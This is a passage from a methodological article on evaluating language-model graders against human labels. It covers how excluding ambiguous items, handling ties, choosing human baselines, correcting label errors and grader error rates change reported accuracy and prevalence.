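A random choice among three graders would be right a third of the time. Balanced accuracy did best, and choosing by accuracy led to about twice the loss. The main text gives the extra error from accuracy or F1 as roughly 30–50%, which is lower than the figures in the paper's own table.

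The exact percentages deserve little weight because the paper describes the set-up in two different ways. The main text gives 200 graded replies per model and 800 labelled items, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same table. The order of the weaker measures also changes, with F1 worst in the table but accuracy worst in the appendix's runs with moderate and large samples. Balanced accuracy had the smallest average loss in every variation that Collot and colleagues tried, including labelled sets with very few positives.

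The random graders are a bigger limitation. Collot and colleagues drew recall and the false-alarm rate independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Half of the resulting graders are worse than a coin toss, and in one scenario out of eight, all three are. Only 4% have both recall and specificity of at least 80%. In practice, researchers discard poor graders early and then choose between decent ones that err in different directions, like Models A and B. The simulation is little help with that choice, because its graders mostly differ in overall quality.

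It also leaves out kappa and MCC, and MCC would have been a serious rival. The two measures are related by

MCC = J × √[p(1 − p) / (r(1 − r))],

where r is again the model's yes-rate. A grader shrinks the true difference between two models by a factor of J, so a high J gives a larger measured difference. But the measured rates also vary from sample to sample, by an amount proportional to √(r(1 − r)), and a grader that flags a lot produces noisier rates. On a given test set, MCC ranks graders by the size of the measured difference relative to that noise.

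Suppose two chatbots write harmful replies 8% and 12% of the time, and a team uses Model A or Model B to grade 2,000 replies from each. The measured rates would average 7.9% and 10.1% with Model A, and 18.4% and 21.6% with Model B. The difference is larger with B, at 3.1 points against 2.3, but it is also noisier, so both differences are about 2.5 standard errors. The two graders would be almost equally likely to identify the worse chatbot, although their balanced accuracies differ by more than 10 points. B has a clear advantage only when the behaviour's prevalence is well above 11%. Most of the rates that Collot and colleagues simulated are that high, but rates of rare safety violations are not.

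## What happens when ambiguous cases are left out

Accuracy, kappa and the other measures are all calculated from the four counts, so an item that researchers remove before counting affects none of them. Researchers mostly remove items that people find hard to judge. Models usually do worse on those items too, so removing them tends to raise the scores.

### How unclear cases leave a test set

Researchers may keep only the items on which every judge gave the same answer. The share of items left depends on the material. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest on four sets of texts with yes/no labels for hate speech, sexism, abuse or offensive language. All annotators agreed on 86% of the items in one set and on 69%, 65% and 42% in the others. The 42% set was unusual because its creators had picked tweets likely to divide people.

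The share of items with unanimous judgements also shrinks as the number of judges grows. If pairs of judges agree on 87% of yes/no items on average, three judges will all agree on only about 80%. With six judges and a five-point scale, unanimity can be rare. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ratings of 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. All six raters gave the same score for how well the message described the change in only 34 cases (8.5%). Keeping only those cases made the confidence intervals 1.3 to 2 times as wide.

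Items also drop out when a judge answers "cannot tell", or when people comparing two replies call a tie. Others drop out because the model abstains, refuses to judge a text, or answers in a format that the researchers' software cannot read. If a safety grader refuses mainly on the most violent texts, dropping its refusals removes the items that matter most.

### What the remaining score measures

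Coverage is the share of all items that remain in the score. Accuracy on the full set is a weighted average:

full accuracy = coverage × accuracy on kept items + (1 − coverage) × accuracy on dropped items

Subtracting this from the accuracy on kept items shows how much exclusion raises the score:

increase = (1 − coverage) × (accuracy on kept items − accuracy on dropped items)

The increase in accuracy from leaving out ambiguous cases is zero only if the model does equally well on ambiguous and clear cases. Otherwise, the reported accuracy only measures how often the model matches people on cases that people find clear.

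Even if the dropped items have no labels, researchers can calculate the lowest and highest possible accuracy on the full set. Suppose a model matches people on 90% of the kept items, and those items make up 80% of the full set. Its accuracy on the full set would be 72% if it were wrong on every dropped item and 92% if it were right on every one.

### Clear and ambiguous texts in 14 studies

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three doctoral students drew 100 random texts from each of 14 published political science studies. Every task was a yes/no question, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning. The students and 13 language models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, labelled the same texts from the same written instructions. The students did not discuss difficult cases with each other.

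They then set one student's labels aside. A text counted as clear if the other two students agreed on its label, and as ambiguous otherwise. They compared each model's predictions with the labels they had set aside, repeated this for all three students and averaged the results. The label used for scoring therefore played no part in deciding whether a text was clear.

In the seven studies where the students agreed with each other most consistently, the models matched the held-out student on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%.

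If 20% of test items were ambiguous, the first pair of figures would give a full accuracy of 0.8 × 89% + 0.2 × 66%, or about 84%. A paper that left out the ambiguous items would report 89%. In the studies, the students' agreement rates imply that about 13% of cases were ambiguous in the more consistent group and 25% in the other. Full accuracy was therefore about 86% and 77% respectively, and leaving out the ambiguous cases would have added three or four points.

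The effect is larger if researchers score against a majority vote and drop every two-to-one split, which is closer to common practice. On an ambiguous text, the other two students disagree, so the held-out student's label is always the majority label and the 66% is also the models' agreement with the majority. But the clear texts include some on which the held-out student disagreed with the other two, and a sensible model would rarely match those labels. Without those texts, the models' accuracy on unanimous texts in the more consistent group is roughly 93%. Their accuracy against the majority on all the texts in that group would be roughly 88%.

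The models also disagreed more on the texts that divided the students. On a scale where 0 means that all 13 models agree and 0.5 that they split evenly, disagreement in the more consistent group averaged 0.075 on texts where the students were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the texts or the instructions. For one study, the students rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Their agreement, corrected for chance, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed with them more, though two small older models did worse. Better instructions can therefore make some ambiguous items usable, although this was tested on only one study. The original instructions were also reconstructed from published articles, so they may have been vaguer than the ones the first researchers used.

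### Who decides that an item is ambiguous

Researchers can also use a model's uncertainty to identify unclear items, but this may select quite different ones. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, asked crowd workers whether each of 1,000 arguments from a British television debate programme was political, with three people labelling each one. They chose 800 arguments on which a group of 12 models was confident and 200 on which it was undecided.

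GPT-4o matched the human majority on 71.4% of the confident items and 57.0% of the undecided ones. The researchers reported an overall score of 68.5%, which is 0.8 × 71.4% + 0.2 × 57.0%. They chose to make 20% of the items undecided, so a different mix would have given a different overall score.

Robinson and colleagues list results for ten models, nine of which scored exactly 71.4% on the confident items. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was the only one not among the 12 models whose confidence determined the selection of items. Leaving out the undecided items would have produced a nine-way tie, because those nine models gave the same answers on the remaining items. On the undecided items, the ten models scored between 46% and 57%.

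People agreed only slightly more on items that models classified confidently than on items where the models were undecided. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several people that is 0 at chance level and 1 when they always agree, was 0.317 for the confident items and 0.259 for the undecided ones. People can disagree even when models are confident, so a paper that drops "ambiguous" items needs to explain whether it means ambiguous to models or to people.

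### How exclusion changes the class balance

Ambiguous items are often more common in one class than in the other. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 items are positive. Researchers drop 200 ambiguous items, 150 of them positive. A model is right on 90% of the clear items and 60% of the ambiguous ones.

| | All items | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Positive items | 300 | 150 | 150 |
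| Prevalence | 30% | 18.75% | 75% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 70% | 81.25% | 25% |
| Accuracy of the model | 84% | 90% | 60% |

Excluding the ambiguous cases raises the model's accuracy by 6 points but raises the majority baseline by 11.25, so the model's lead over the baseline shrinks from 14 points to 8.75. A model that was right on 80% of the kept items and 80% of the excluded items would beat the baseline by 10 points on the full set but fall below it on the kept items.

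The share of positives among the kept items is also a poor estimate of how common the behaviour is. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes reporting a range instead, by counting every ambiguous item first as "no" and then as "yes". In the example, the range is 15% to 35%, which includes the 30% that the full labels give. The kept items alone give 18.75%, which is far too low.

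One of the 14 political science studies shows how much leaving out ambiguous cases can change prevalence. Three students identified texts about commercial issues, and any two of them agreed on 90% of the texts on average. The published agreement figures imply that the students split on 15 of the 100 texts, and that only about 26 of their 300 labels were "yes". Each split text has at least one "yes", so the students can have unanimously labelled at most three or four texts "yes". A majority vote would give somewhere between four and twelve positives among the 100 texts, while dropping the split texts could leave none.

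Leaving out ambiguous cases can also remove one group's judgements. In one of the datasets that Leonardelli and colleagues used, three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three people in a control group labelled tweets about immigration and Brexit. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, all three immigrants labelled the tweet hateful and the control group did not. Dropping these ties would remove only tweets that every annotator from the targeted group had called hateful.

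### Ties between two answers

When people compare two replies, researchers often report agreement with and without ties, and the two figures can be far apart. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) was an early test of language models as graders. On the first questions in MT-Bench conversations, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 66% of the time when ties counted as a possible answer and 85% of the time when ties were left out. The paper's conclusion cites agreement of over 80%.

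Agreement was 66% on all 1,343 votes and 85% on the 859 that were kept, so coverage was 64%. By the formula, agreement on the 484 dropped votes was about 32%, which is about chance level with three options. Without ties, only two options remain and chance level is 50%, which accounts for part of the rise from 66% to 85%.

Some of these ties came from the grader's inconsistency. The researchers showed GPT-4 each pair of replies in both orders and recorded a tie if its verdict changed. Leaving out ties therefore also left out the comparisons in which the order had affected the verdict.

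The problem with ignoring this is clearer in their results from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of replies. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and is approximate because of rounding.

| Grader | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Coverage | Agreement on dropped votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% | 24% |
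| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% | 48% | 24% |

When ties are left out, the three graders are within four points of each other. When ties are counted, GPT-4 leads by at least ten points, mostly because it gave a consistent winner more often and so kept more of its votes in the score. The researchers also noticed this and described GPT-4 as less affected by reply order.

A grader can also call too few ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie in only 4.25% of single-question comparisons. It picked the same winner as people in 2,298 comparisons and the opposite winner in 1,102. A second method, which scores replies by the pieces of information they contain, picked the same winner in 1,862 and the opposite winner in 817. With ties left out, the second method is more accurate, at 69.5% against 67.6%, even though GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 436 more winners. The choice between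 them depends on how much worse a reversed verdict is than a tie.

Researchers sometimes count a tie as agreement with any answer, which raises the score even more. Under this rule, a grader that always called a tie would score 100%. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) reports agreement between two graders, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, in six sets of comparisons. Agreement ranged from 30.5% to 76.5% when a tie matched only another tie, and from 86.5% to 99% when a tie matched any answer.

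### Leaving out, recoding or keeping a third answer

Rao and Callison-Burch work through an example in which people and a grader can each answer "yes", "no" or "cannot assess" on 100 items.

| | Grader: yes | Grader: no | Grader: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: yes | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| People: no | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| People: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

They calculate the results in three ways: leaving out every item with a "cannot assess", counting "cannot assess" as "no", and keeping it as a third class. The other two rows below come from the same 100 items.

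| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items scored | Accuracy | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 70 | 71.4% | 0.416 | 75.0% |
| Counted as "no" | 100 | 70.0% | 0.394 | 66.7% |
| Counted as "yes" | 100 | 70.0% | 0.341 | 76.9% |
| Third class | 100 | 60.0% | 0.370 | – |
| Left out if from people, an error if from the grader | 80 | 62.5% | – | – |

The same judgements give an accuracy anywhere between 60% and 71.4%, depending on how ambiguous cases are handled. Dropping 30 items leaves a coverage of 70% and gives an accuracy of 71.4%. The model and the human match on 10 of the dropped items, because both answer "cannot assess". Counting those matches as correct gives an accuracy over all items of 0.7 × 71.4% + 0.3 × 33.3% = 60%.

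Each treatment suits a different use. Leaving ambiguous items out measures how often the grader and the human judges agree when both answer "yes" or "no". Counting "cannot assess" as "no" makes sense for a checklist on which a point counts only if the text clearly demonstrates it, but a grader that abstains on a doubtful item then gets the same score as one that confidently says "no". Making "cannot assess" a third class tests whether the grader recognises the cases that people cannot decide. But plain accuracy then treats a "yes" against a "no" the same as a "yes" against a "cannot assess", so Rao and Callison-Burch ask researchers to state how much weight each kind of mismatch gets. Counting the grader's abstentions as errors is the right choice if the grader will have to answer every item in practice.

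Leaving out abstentions also rewards a grader for abstaining more often. A grader that answers only the easiest fifth of its items may have near-perfect accuracy on them. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore want researchers to report abstention, tie and invalid-output rates as results in their own right. In their view, a kappa of 0.7 from a grader that abstains on 40% of items is not comparable with the same kappa from one that abstains on 5%.

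Middle grades raise the same problem. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems that write long research reports. Human experts and three grading models judged whether each report satisfied, partially satisfied or did not satisfy a list of criteria. The macro-F1 between the experts and the models was 0.53 to 0.57 with three grades, and 0.72 to 0.76 after the researchers merged "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied".

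Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones. The 20-point rise is weak evidence for that, because two classes are easier to match than three. If the three grades were equally common, merging two of them would raise a random guesser's macro-F1 from 0.33 to 0.50.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tested whether models abandon correct positions when users challenge them, gives better evidence that middle grades cause disagreement. It compared a grader's labels with human labels on 152 replies. Most mismatches were near the boundary of the middle label, partial capitulation, and few were between the two extremes.

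Merging a middle grade also changes the rates that researchers report. The best system in the study by Sharma and colleagues, Gemini's research agent, met 67.7% of the weighted criteria when partial satisfaction earned half credit, and 61.5% when it earned none. Full credit for partial satisfaction would have raised the rate to about 73.9%, with the same reports and verdicts.

### Scoring against the spread of answers

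Instead of removing disagreement, researchers can make it part of the correct answer. If two of five people say "yes", the target becomes 40%. Leonardelli and colleagues used this approach in their contest and made cross-entropy the main score. For a single yes/no item it is

−[q × ln(m) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − m)],

where q is the share of people who said "yes" and m is the probability that the model gives to "yes". Lower is better. For the item with two "yes" answers out of five, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 40% scores 0.67. One that gives it 5% scores 1.23, and one that gives it 95% scores 1.82. By accuracy, the models at 40% and 5% are equally right, since both lean towards the majority's "no". Cross-entropy penalises the second one for being sure about an item that divided people.

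Scoring a model's probabilities against the split in human labels with cross-entropy has practical drawbacks. The model has to produce a probability, which many graders do not. Several people have to label each item, and five people give only a rough estimate of how a larger group would split. Cross-entropy is also hard to interpret alone, because the best possible score is 0 for a unanimous item and 0.69 for an evenly split one. The best score in the contest was 0.185 on the dataset with the most agreement and 0.472 on the one with the least, but this does not by itself mean the models handled the second dataset worse.

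In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimate how consistently each annotator would repeat their own answers, in order to separate stable opinions from slips. They then compare each prediction with every annotator's stable opinion, so the people whom a majority vote overrules still count. Scored this way, a model that detects toxic comments fell from an AUC-ROC of 0.95 to 0.73. The drop shows how much disagreement the usual score had hidden, but it does not mean that a better model could have reached 0.95 by this method, because no single prediction can match annotators who firmly disagree with each other.

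### When leaving cases out is right

Some items have no correct answer, and scoring a model on them adds only noise. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) corrected a test in which models choose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. Three lexicographers independently reviewed 363 of the test's 4,917 items without seeing the existing labels. Following a rule set in advance, the researchers kept an item only if at least two reviewers chose the same sense, and they removed 56. On 27 of these, at least two reviewers said they could not answer, and on the other 29 there was no majority. The researchers published every reviewer's choice, so readers can check each removal.

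Coverage in that test is 98.9%, and the best model scored 95.6% on the remaining items. Even if it had been wrong on all 56 removed items, it would have scored 94.5%. That difference is small for judging how good the model is, but it could affect a ranking because the leading models' scores are very close.

Leaving out items with tied votes is also better than inventing labels for them. Leonardelli and colleagues gave tied items random yes/no labels for their secondary scores, and any model will match only half of such labels on average. If 10% of the items were ties, a model that got all the remaining items right would average 95% accuracy.

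Leaving out ambiguous cases can also match how people will use a model. If a moderation team plans to act on a model's confident verdicts and read the rest themselves, the relevant figures are the model's accuracy on the confident verdicts and the share of items the team will have to read. This works because the team can see how confident the model is about each new item. Since nobody has judged those items yet, the team cannot know which ones people would agree on, so a model's accuracy on unanimous items does not describe any group of new cases that the team could pick out in advance.

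For tests of subjective judgements, He and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items with high, partial and low human agreement. This keeps ambiguous cases in the results and lets readers see whether a model fails on clear ones, which is usually more serious.

A paper that excludes items should state the rule, whether the researchers fixed it before seeing the model's answers, and how many items they excluded for each reason. It should also give prevalence before and after the exclusions, and accuracy on the excluded items if they have usable labels. For the invented example, the paper could write: "The model matched the human label on 90% of the 800 items that people found clear (prevalence 18.75%, majority baseline 81.25%). It matched the majority label on 60% of the 200 items that people disagreed on. Accuracy on all 1,000 items was 84% (prevalence 30%, majority baseline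 70%)."

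## Comparing the model's accuracy with agreement between people

An accuracy of 85% can be excellent or poor, depending on how often people match the reference label. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each checked for several findings, with the majority answer as the reference label. The average accuracy of three other radiologists was 81% for an enlarged heart, 86% for lung opacity (a pale area in the lung) and 93% for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. A model with 85% accuracy on each finding would be 4 points above the radiologists' average for enlarged hearts, 1 point below it for lung opacity and 8 points below it for support devices.

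### The score to expect from an expert

Elangovan and colleagues explain such differences with a simple probability model. Suppose the reference label is a majority answer, and an expert sides with the majority on each item with probability q. The expert's expected accuracy is then q. If five experts split three to two, q is about 0.6, and another expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the label on at least 80 out of 100 such items. If nine out of ten experts typically agree, the chance is 99%.

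Expected F1 also depends on m, the share of positive items. Among N items, the expert gets mqN true positives and makes (1 − q)N errors. Putting these into the formula for F1 gives

expected F1 = 2mq / (2mq + 1 − q).

An expert with q = 0.9 therefore has an expected F1 of 90% if half of the items are positive, 64% if one in ten is and 15% if one in a hundred is. The expected accuracy is 90% in all three cases. A model's F1 of 64% on a fairly rare disease may be as good as an expert's.

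The formula assumes that experts side with the majority equally often on positive and negative items. An expert who had 90% accuracy at 10% prevalence but caught only 60% of the positives would have an F1 of 55%, not 64%. Researchers cannot estimate q if they collect only one label per item. When a third doctor settles a disagreement between two others, the label is still uncertain, because a different third doctor might have decided the other way.

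### Where the radiologists agreed and where they split

The X-ray results are close to what the model predicts. Across nine findings, the three outside radiologists averaged about 95% accuracy where all five had agreed and 63% where the five had split three to two. The table compares them with Gemini 3, one of four models in the test.

| Votes of the five | Enlarged heart: radiologists | Enlarged heart: Gemini 3 | Lung opacity: radiologists | Lung opacity: Gemini 3 | Support devices: radiologists | Support devices: Gemini 3 |
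|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 98% | 91% | 96% | 89% | 98% | 72% |
| 4–1 | 79% | 72% | 83% | 82% | 90% | 77% |
| 3–2 | 66% | 63% | 62% | 59% | 67% | 62% |
| All 500 | 81% | 75% | 86% | 81% | 93% | 72% |

For support devices, the gap between the radiologists and Gemini 3 shrinks from 26 points on the unanimous X-rays to 5 on those with a three-to-two split. The smaller gap does not mean that the model is nearly as good as a radiologist on hard cases, because one changed vote among the five would have reversed the label on each of the divided X-rays. Nobody could match those labels reliably, so a good reader had little chance to stand out. The 5-point gap is also very uncertain because it comes from only 50 X-rays. For GPT-5.1 on enlarged hearts, the gap instead grew from 8 points on the unanimous X-rays to 10 on the divided ones.

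Comparisons between models are also less reliable on divided cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Gemini 3 on X-rays where the human judgements split three to two, but worse on those where they were unanimous.

The choice of measure can also hide a gap. On enlarged hearts, Gemini 3's overall F1 was 66% and the radiologists' was 68%, although their accuracies differed by 6 points. On the unanimous X-rays, the F1 gap was 35 points, but only 6 of the 162 X-rays were positive. Always answering "no" on these X-rays would have been 96% accurate, compared with Gemini 3's 91%.

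He and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, and Elangovan and colleagues recommend the same whenever even experts score poorly. Without this separation, a low score could come from a weak model or from an uncertain label.

### A fair human baseline

A human baseline is too high if the people being scored helped to set the labels. Suppose three people label a test set and split two to one on 20% of the items. Two of the three match the majority on those items, so the average person matches it on 80% + 20% × 2/3 = 93.3% of all items. But the average pair agrees on only 80% + 20% × 1/3 = 86.7%. A model that matches the majority on 90% of the items looks worse than people by the first baseline and better by the second, and neither comparison is fair.

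Researchers can avoid this by leaving out one person at a time and scoring that person and the model against the others' answers, as *TasteBench* did for its panellists. They can also recruit extra people who do not help to set the labels, as in the X-ray test.

Elangovan and colleagues had no extra doctors for a second dataset, of about 200,000 mammograms, so they simulated one by picking at random from the labels that had set the reference answer. The simulated doctor was right on 100% of the cases where the two original doctors had agreed, because it could only pick the label they shared. This number therefore doesn't measure how well a real third doctor would do.

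*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on detecting sexism in Arabic comments, compares models with the annotators whose votes set the labels. When the annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen annotator necessarily differs from the majority one time in three. The models were wrong on 30–45% of these comments. A new annotator, whose vote didn't help set the label, would probably differ from the majority more than one time in three, so the models may be closer to human performance than this comparison suggests.

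The comparison also needs to use the same items and the same measure for people and the model. It would be unfair to compare a model's accuracy on clear items with people's agreement on all items, or its accuracy against the majority judgement with the kappa between two people.

### Matching the majority more often than a person does

A model can match the majority more often than a typical person does, because a majority vote cancels out many individual mistakes. Suppose three people are each right on 85% of items and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote is right on 93.9% of items. A fourth, equally accurate person would match that vote on only 80.7% of items, since either the person or the majority can be wrong. A model that consistently gives the most common human answer could match it much more often.

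A model's score can therefore be higher than the agreement between people. Elangovan and colleagues cite simulations in which models had an F1 of 67% and people had 57%.

But a model that matches the majority more often than a person does is not necessarily a better judge. In the same example, a model that is always right matches the majority on 93.9% of items, while a model that copies every majority answer, including the mistakes, matches it on 100%. A model that matches the majority on 85% of items would beat the fourth person's 80.7%, but it could be right on anywhere from 79% to 91% of items, while the fourth person is right on 85%. The model would be at the low end if it repeated all of the majority's mistakes and added its own.

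If no right answer exists beyond what people think, researchers may want a model that matches the majority, but its predictions will reflect only the majority's view.

### Tests for replacing a human annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-out comparison into a formal test. It needs at least three people and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled. Researchers set one person aside and, for each item, calculate the share of the others who agree with the model and the share who agree with that person. The model does at least as well as the person on an item if its share is equal or higher. The person is scored by the same rule, so a tie counts for both.

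The researchers then compare how often the model did at least as well as the person with how often the person did at least as well as the model. Because a model is cheaper, they subtract an allowance ε from the person's rate. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model passes if its rate is significantly higher than the reduced human rate for at least half of the people.

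The results show that raw accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a model passes. On yes/no questions about climate articles, GPT-4o matched the majority on 80% of items and passed against all four annotators. On comparisons of chatbot conversations, its accuracy was 68% and it passed against none of the three experts. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed with 39% accuracy on a task with 16 possible labels, where two people agreed only 33% of the time.

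The size of the allowance can decide whether a model passes. The four models that Calderon and colleagues examined passed on almost every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and failed on almost every one when it was below 0.05. Passing with an allowance of 0.2 means that the model is not much worse than the people, but it may not be as good as they are.

When positives are rare, a model can also pass without finding any of them. Suppose three people all say "no" to 92 of 100 items and "yes" to the other 8. A model that always answers "no" ties with each person on 92 items and loses on 8. This 8-point deficit is well within an allowance of 0.2, so the model passes. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each item by the inverse frequency of the label most people gave it, which gives the two classes equal weight, as balanced accuracy does.

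Calderon and colleagues also prove that a model that always gives the majority vote gets a perfect average score. The test therefore measures closeness to a group's consensus, not to the truth. Weak annotators make the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed with each other. They apply their test to exam results to show why an average of human scores can mislead. A model that scores 70 beats the average of three people who score 80, 80 and 20, but it beats only one of them.

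*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the same people to label every item. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human answers for each and replaces one of the three with the model's answer. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, the replacement increases disagreement by less than a tenth. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs. None passed on the dataset where people agreed most.

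Omar and colleagues could check the test against known answers on one set of images, where people had an average accuracy of 94%. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence for the test on a task where people are mostly right, but the test cannot detect mistakes that the model shares with people. When people barely agree, even a model that guesses at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if Krippendorff's alpha is at least 0.2.

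A model can also pass when compared with all annotators together but fail with some groups of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all annotators. Only Gemma-3-12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed with the Latinx annotators.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) used kappa instead in *Judge's Verdict*. Three trained annotators scored 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing them with a correct answer, and the average kappa between two annotators was 0.801. Of 54 models, 36 gave scores that correlated well with the average human score. Han and colleagues then checked whether each model's average kappa with the three people was within one standard deviation of the average kappa between people. They called the 23 models within that range "human-like" and the 4 above it "super-consistent".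 They say the super-consistent models may be more reliable or may be oversimplifying difficult judgements.

Three people provide only three kappas, so the standard deviation is very uncertain. The published scores also do not fit the stated baseline. GPT-4.1's kappa of 0.792 is below the baseline of 0.801, yet Han and colleagues place it 0.41 standard deviations above the human average. Even with a sound baseline, the method would show only that a model disagrees with people about as much as they disagree with each other, and the disagreements could be about different answers.

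### Errors in the human labels

Some labels are wrong, and correcting them can change a model's score considerably. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had a group of language models relabel 160 items from each of four datasets about whether a text is consistent with its source. Two of the researchers then judged every item on which the models and the original label differed, without seeing either answer. They found that 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. In the dataset with the most errors, correcting the labels raised the models' accuracy from about 66% to 87%. In the other three, the researchers agreed with the original label on more than half of the disputed items.

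The researchers did not check items on which the models and the label agreed. Because the labels are yes/no, correcting any error they could find would raise the models' accuracy. Correcting a label error that the models shared would have lowered it, but the models' answers on those items were still counted as correct.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) followed a similar procedure in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, using GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether summaries contained unsupported claims. One of their two datasets had 235 summaries. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

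| Which model differed from the label | Summaries | Adjudicators sided with that model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini only | 12 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash only | 8 | 6 |
| Both | 21 | 15 |
| Neither | 194 | Not checked |

GPT-5 Mini gained 16 correct answers and lost 6 where only Gemini had actually been right, so its accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2%. Gemini gained 21 and lost 1, which raised its accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2%. But if just 10 of the 194 unchecked labels were wrong, both models would lose 10 correct answers, which would put GPT-5 Mini back at 86.0% and Gemini at 91.9%.

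The procedure favoured the models in other ways. The two adjudicators saw the original label and the models' explanations before deciding. If they could not agree, a majority of five votes decided the label, and two of those votes came from the models. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), a study of labels for objects in images, found that people tended to confirm a proposed label in some datasets but hardly at all in others. Atasoy and colleagues did not test how much the explanations swayed their adjudicators. For the second dataset, they judged only 100 of 242 conflicts and assumed the rest would turn out the same way.

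A complete correction needs both kinds of error. If a is the accuracy against the original labels, x the share of matches where the label is wrong and y the share of mismatches where it is wrong, then for yes/no labels

corrected accuracy = a × (1 − x) + (1 − a) × y.

Checking only the mismatches assumes that all the matches have correct labels. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reports that 13 of GPT-4o's apparent errors (41.9%) were annotators' errors. These figures imply a test of 200 items, with accuracy rising from 84.5% to 91% once those labels are corrected. The paper calls the higher figure premature because nobody had checked the matches, although it expects errors there to be rare. If 13 of the 169 matches (7.7%) had wrong labels, the gain would disappear.

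Evidence from image recognition suggests that errors can be common even where a model's answer matches the label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored models on a benchmark of images that earlier models had got wrong. Under strict rescoring, the best model gained credit for 26% of its original errors but lost credit for 13% of its original successes. Assuming its original accuracy on these images equalled its score on the wider benchmark, about 62.5%, it gained 9.8 points and lost 8.1. Rescoring only its errors would therefore have shown a gain of almost 10 points instead of under 2. These images have many possible labels and come from a deliberately difficult set, so the losses may be smaller on an ordinary yes/no test.

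Using one model to choose which items to relabel can also distort its comparison with other models. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a benchmark that deliberately includes many items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had disagreed with the original labels. The researchers urge caution in interpreting Claude's score, even though the main annotators did not see its answers.

Researchers can avoid much of this by mixing a random sample of the matches with the mismatches and having people relabel them all without seeing the earlier answers. If 5% of 200 sampled matches have wrong labels, the margin of error on that share is about 3 percentage points either side. For a model with 85% accuracy, that makes the corrected accuracy uncertain by about 2.6 points.

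## From a grader's accuracy to the rates it reports

Researchers mostly use a grader to measure the share of replies that get a "yes" verdict, for example as a benchmark pass rate or a chatbot's violation rate. They check the grader against people to find out whether to trust that share. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates, every day, the share of views that went to content that breaks its rules. A language model labels a sample of posts, so its errors directly affect the estimate. The system alerts a member of staff if the rate moves by more than a set amount in a week.

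### The measured rate

Suppose a grader looks for harmful replies. It flags a share of the harmful ones equal to its recall, and a share of the harmless ones equal to its false-alarm rate (1 − specificity). Adding the two gives the rate it reports:

measured rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

In the invented example, Model A flags 60% of harmful replies and 3.3% of harmless ones. If 10% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, A reports a harm rate of 9%, with 6% from harmful replies and 3% from harmless ones. Model B flags 90% of harmful replies and 12.2% of harmless ones, so it reports 9% + 11% = 20%, twice the true rate.

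Model A is nearly right at 10% because its 40 misses and 30 false alarms almost cancel out. At a true rate of 30% it reports 20.3%, almost 10 points too low. An imperfect grader with some skill reports the correct rate at only one true rate:

(1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − recall)]

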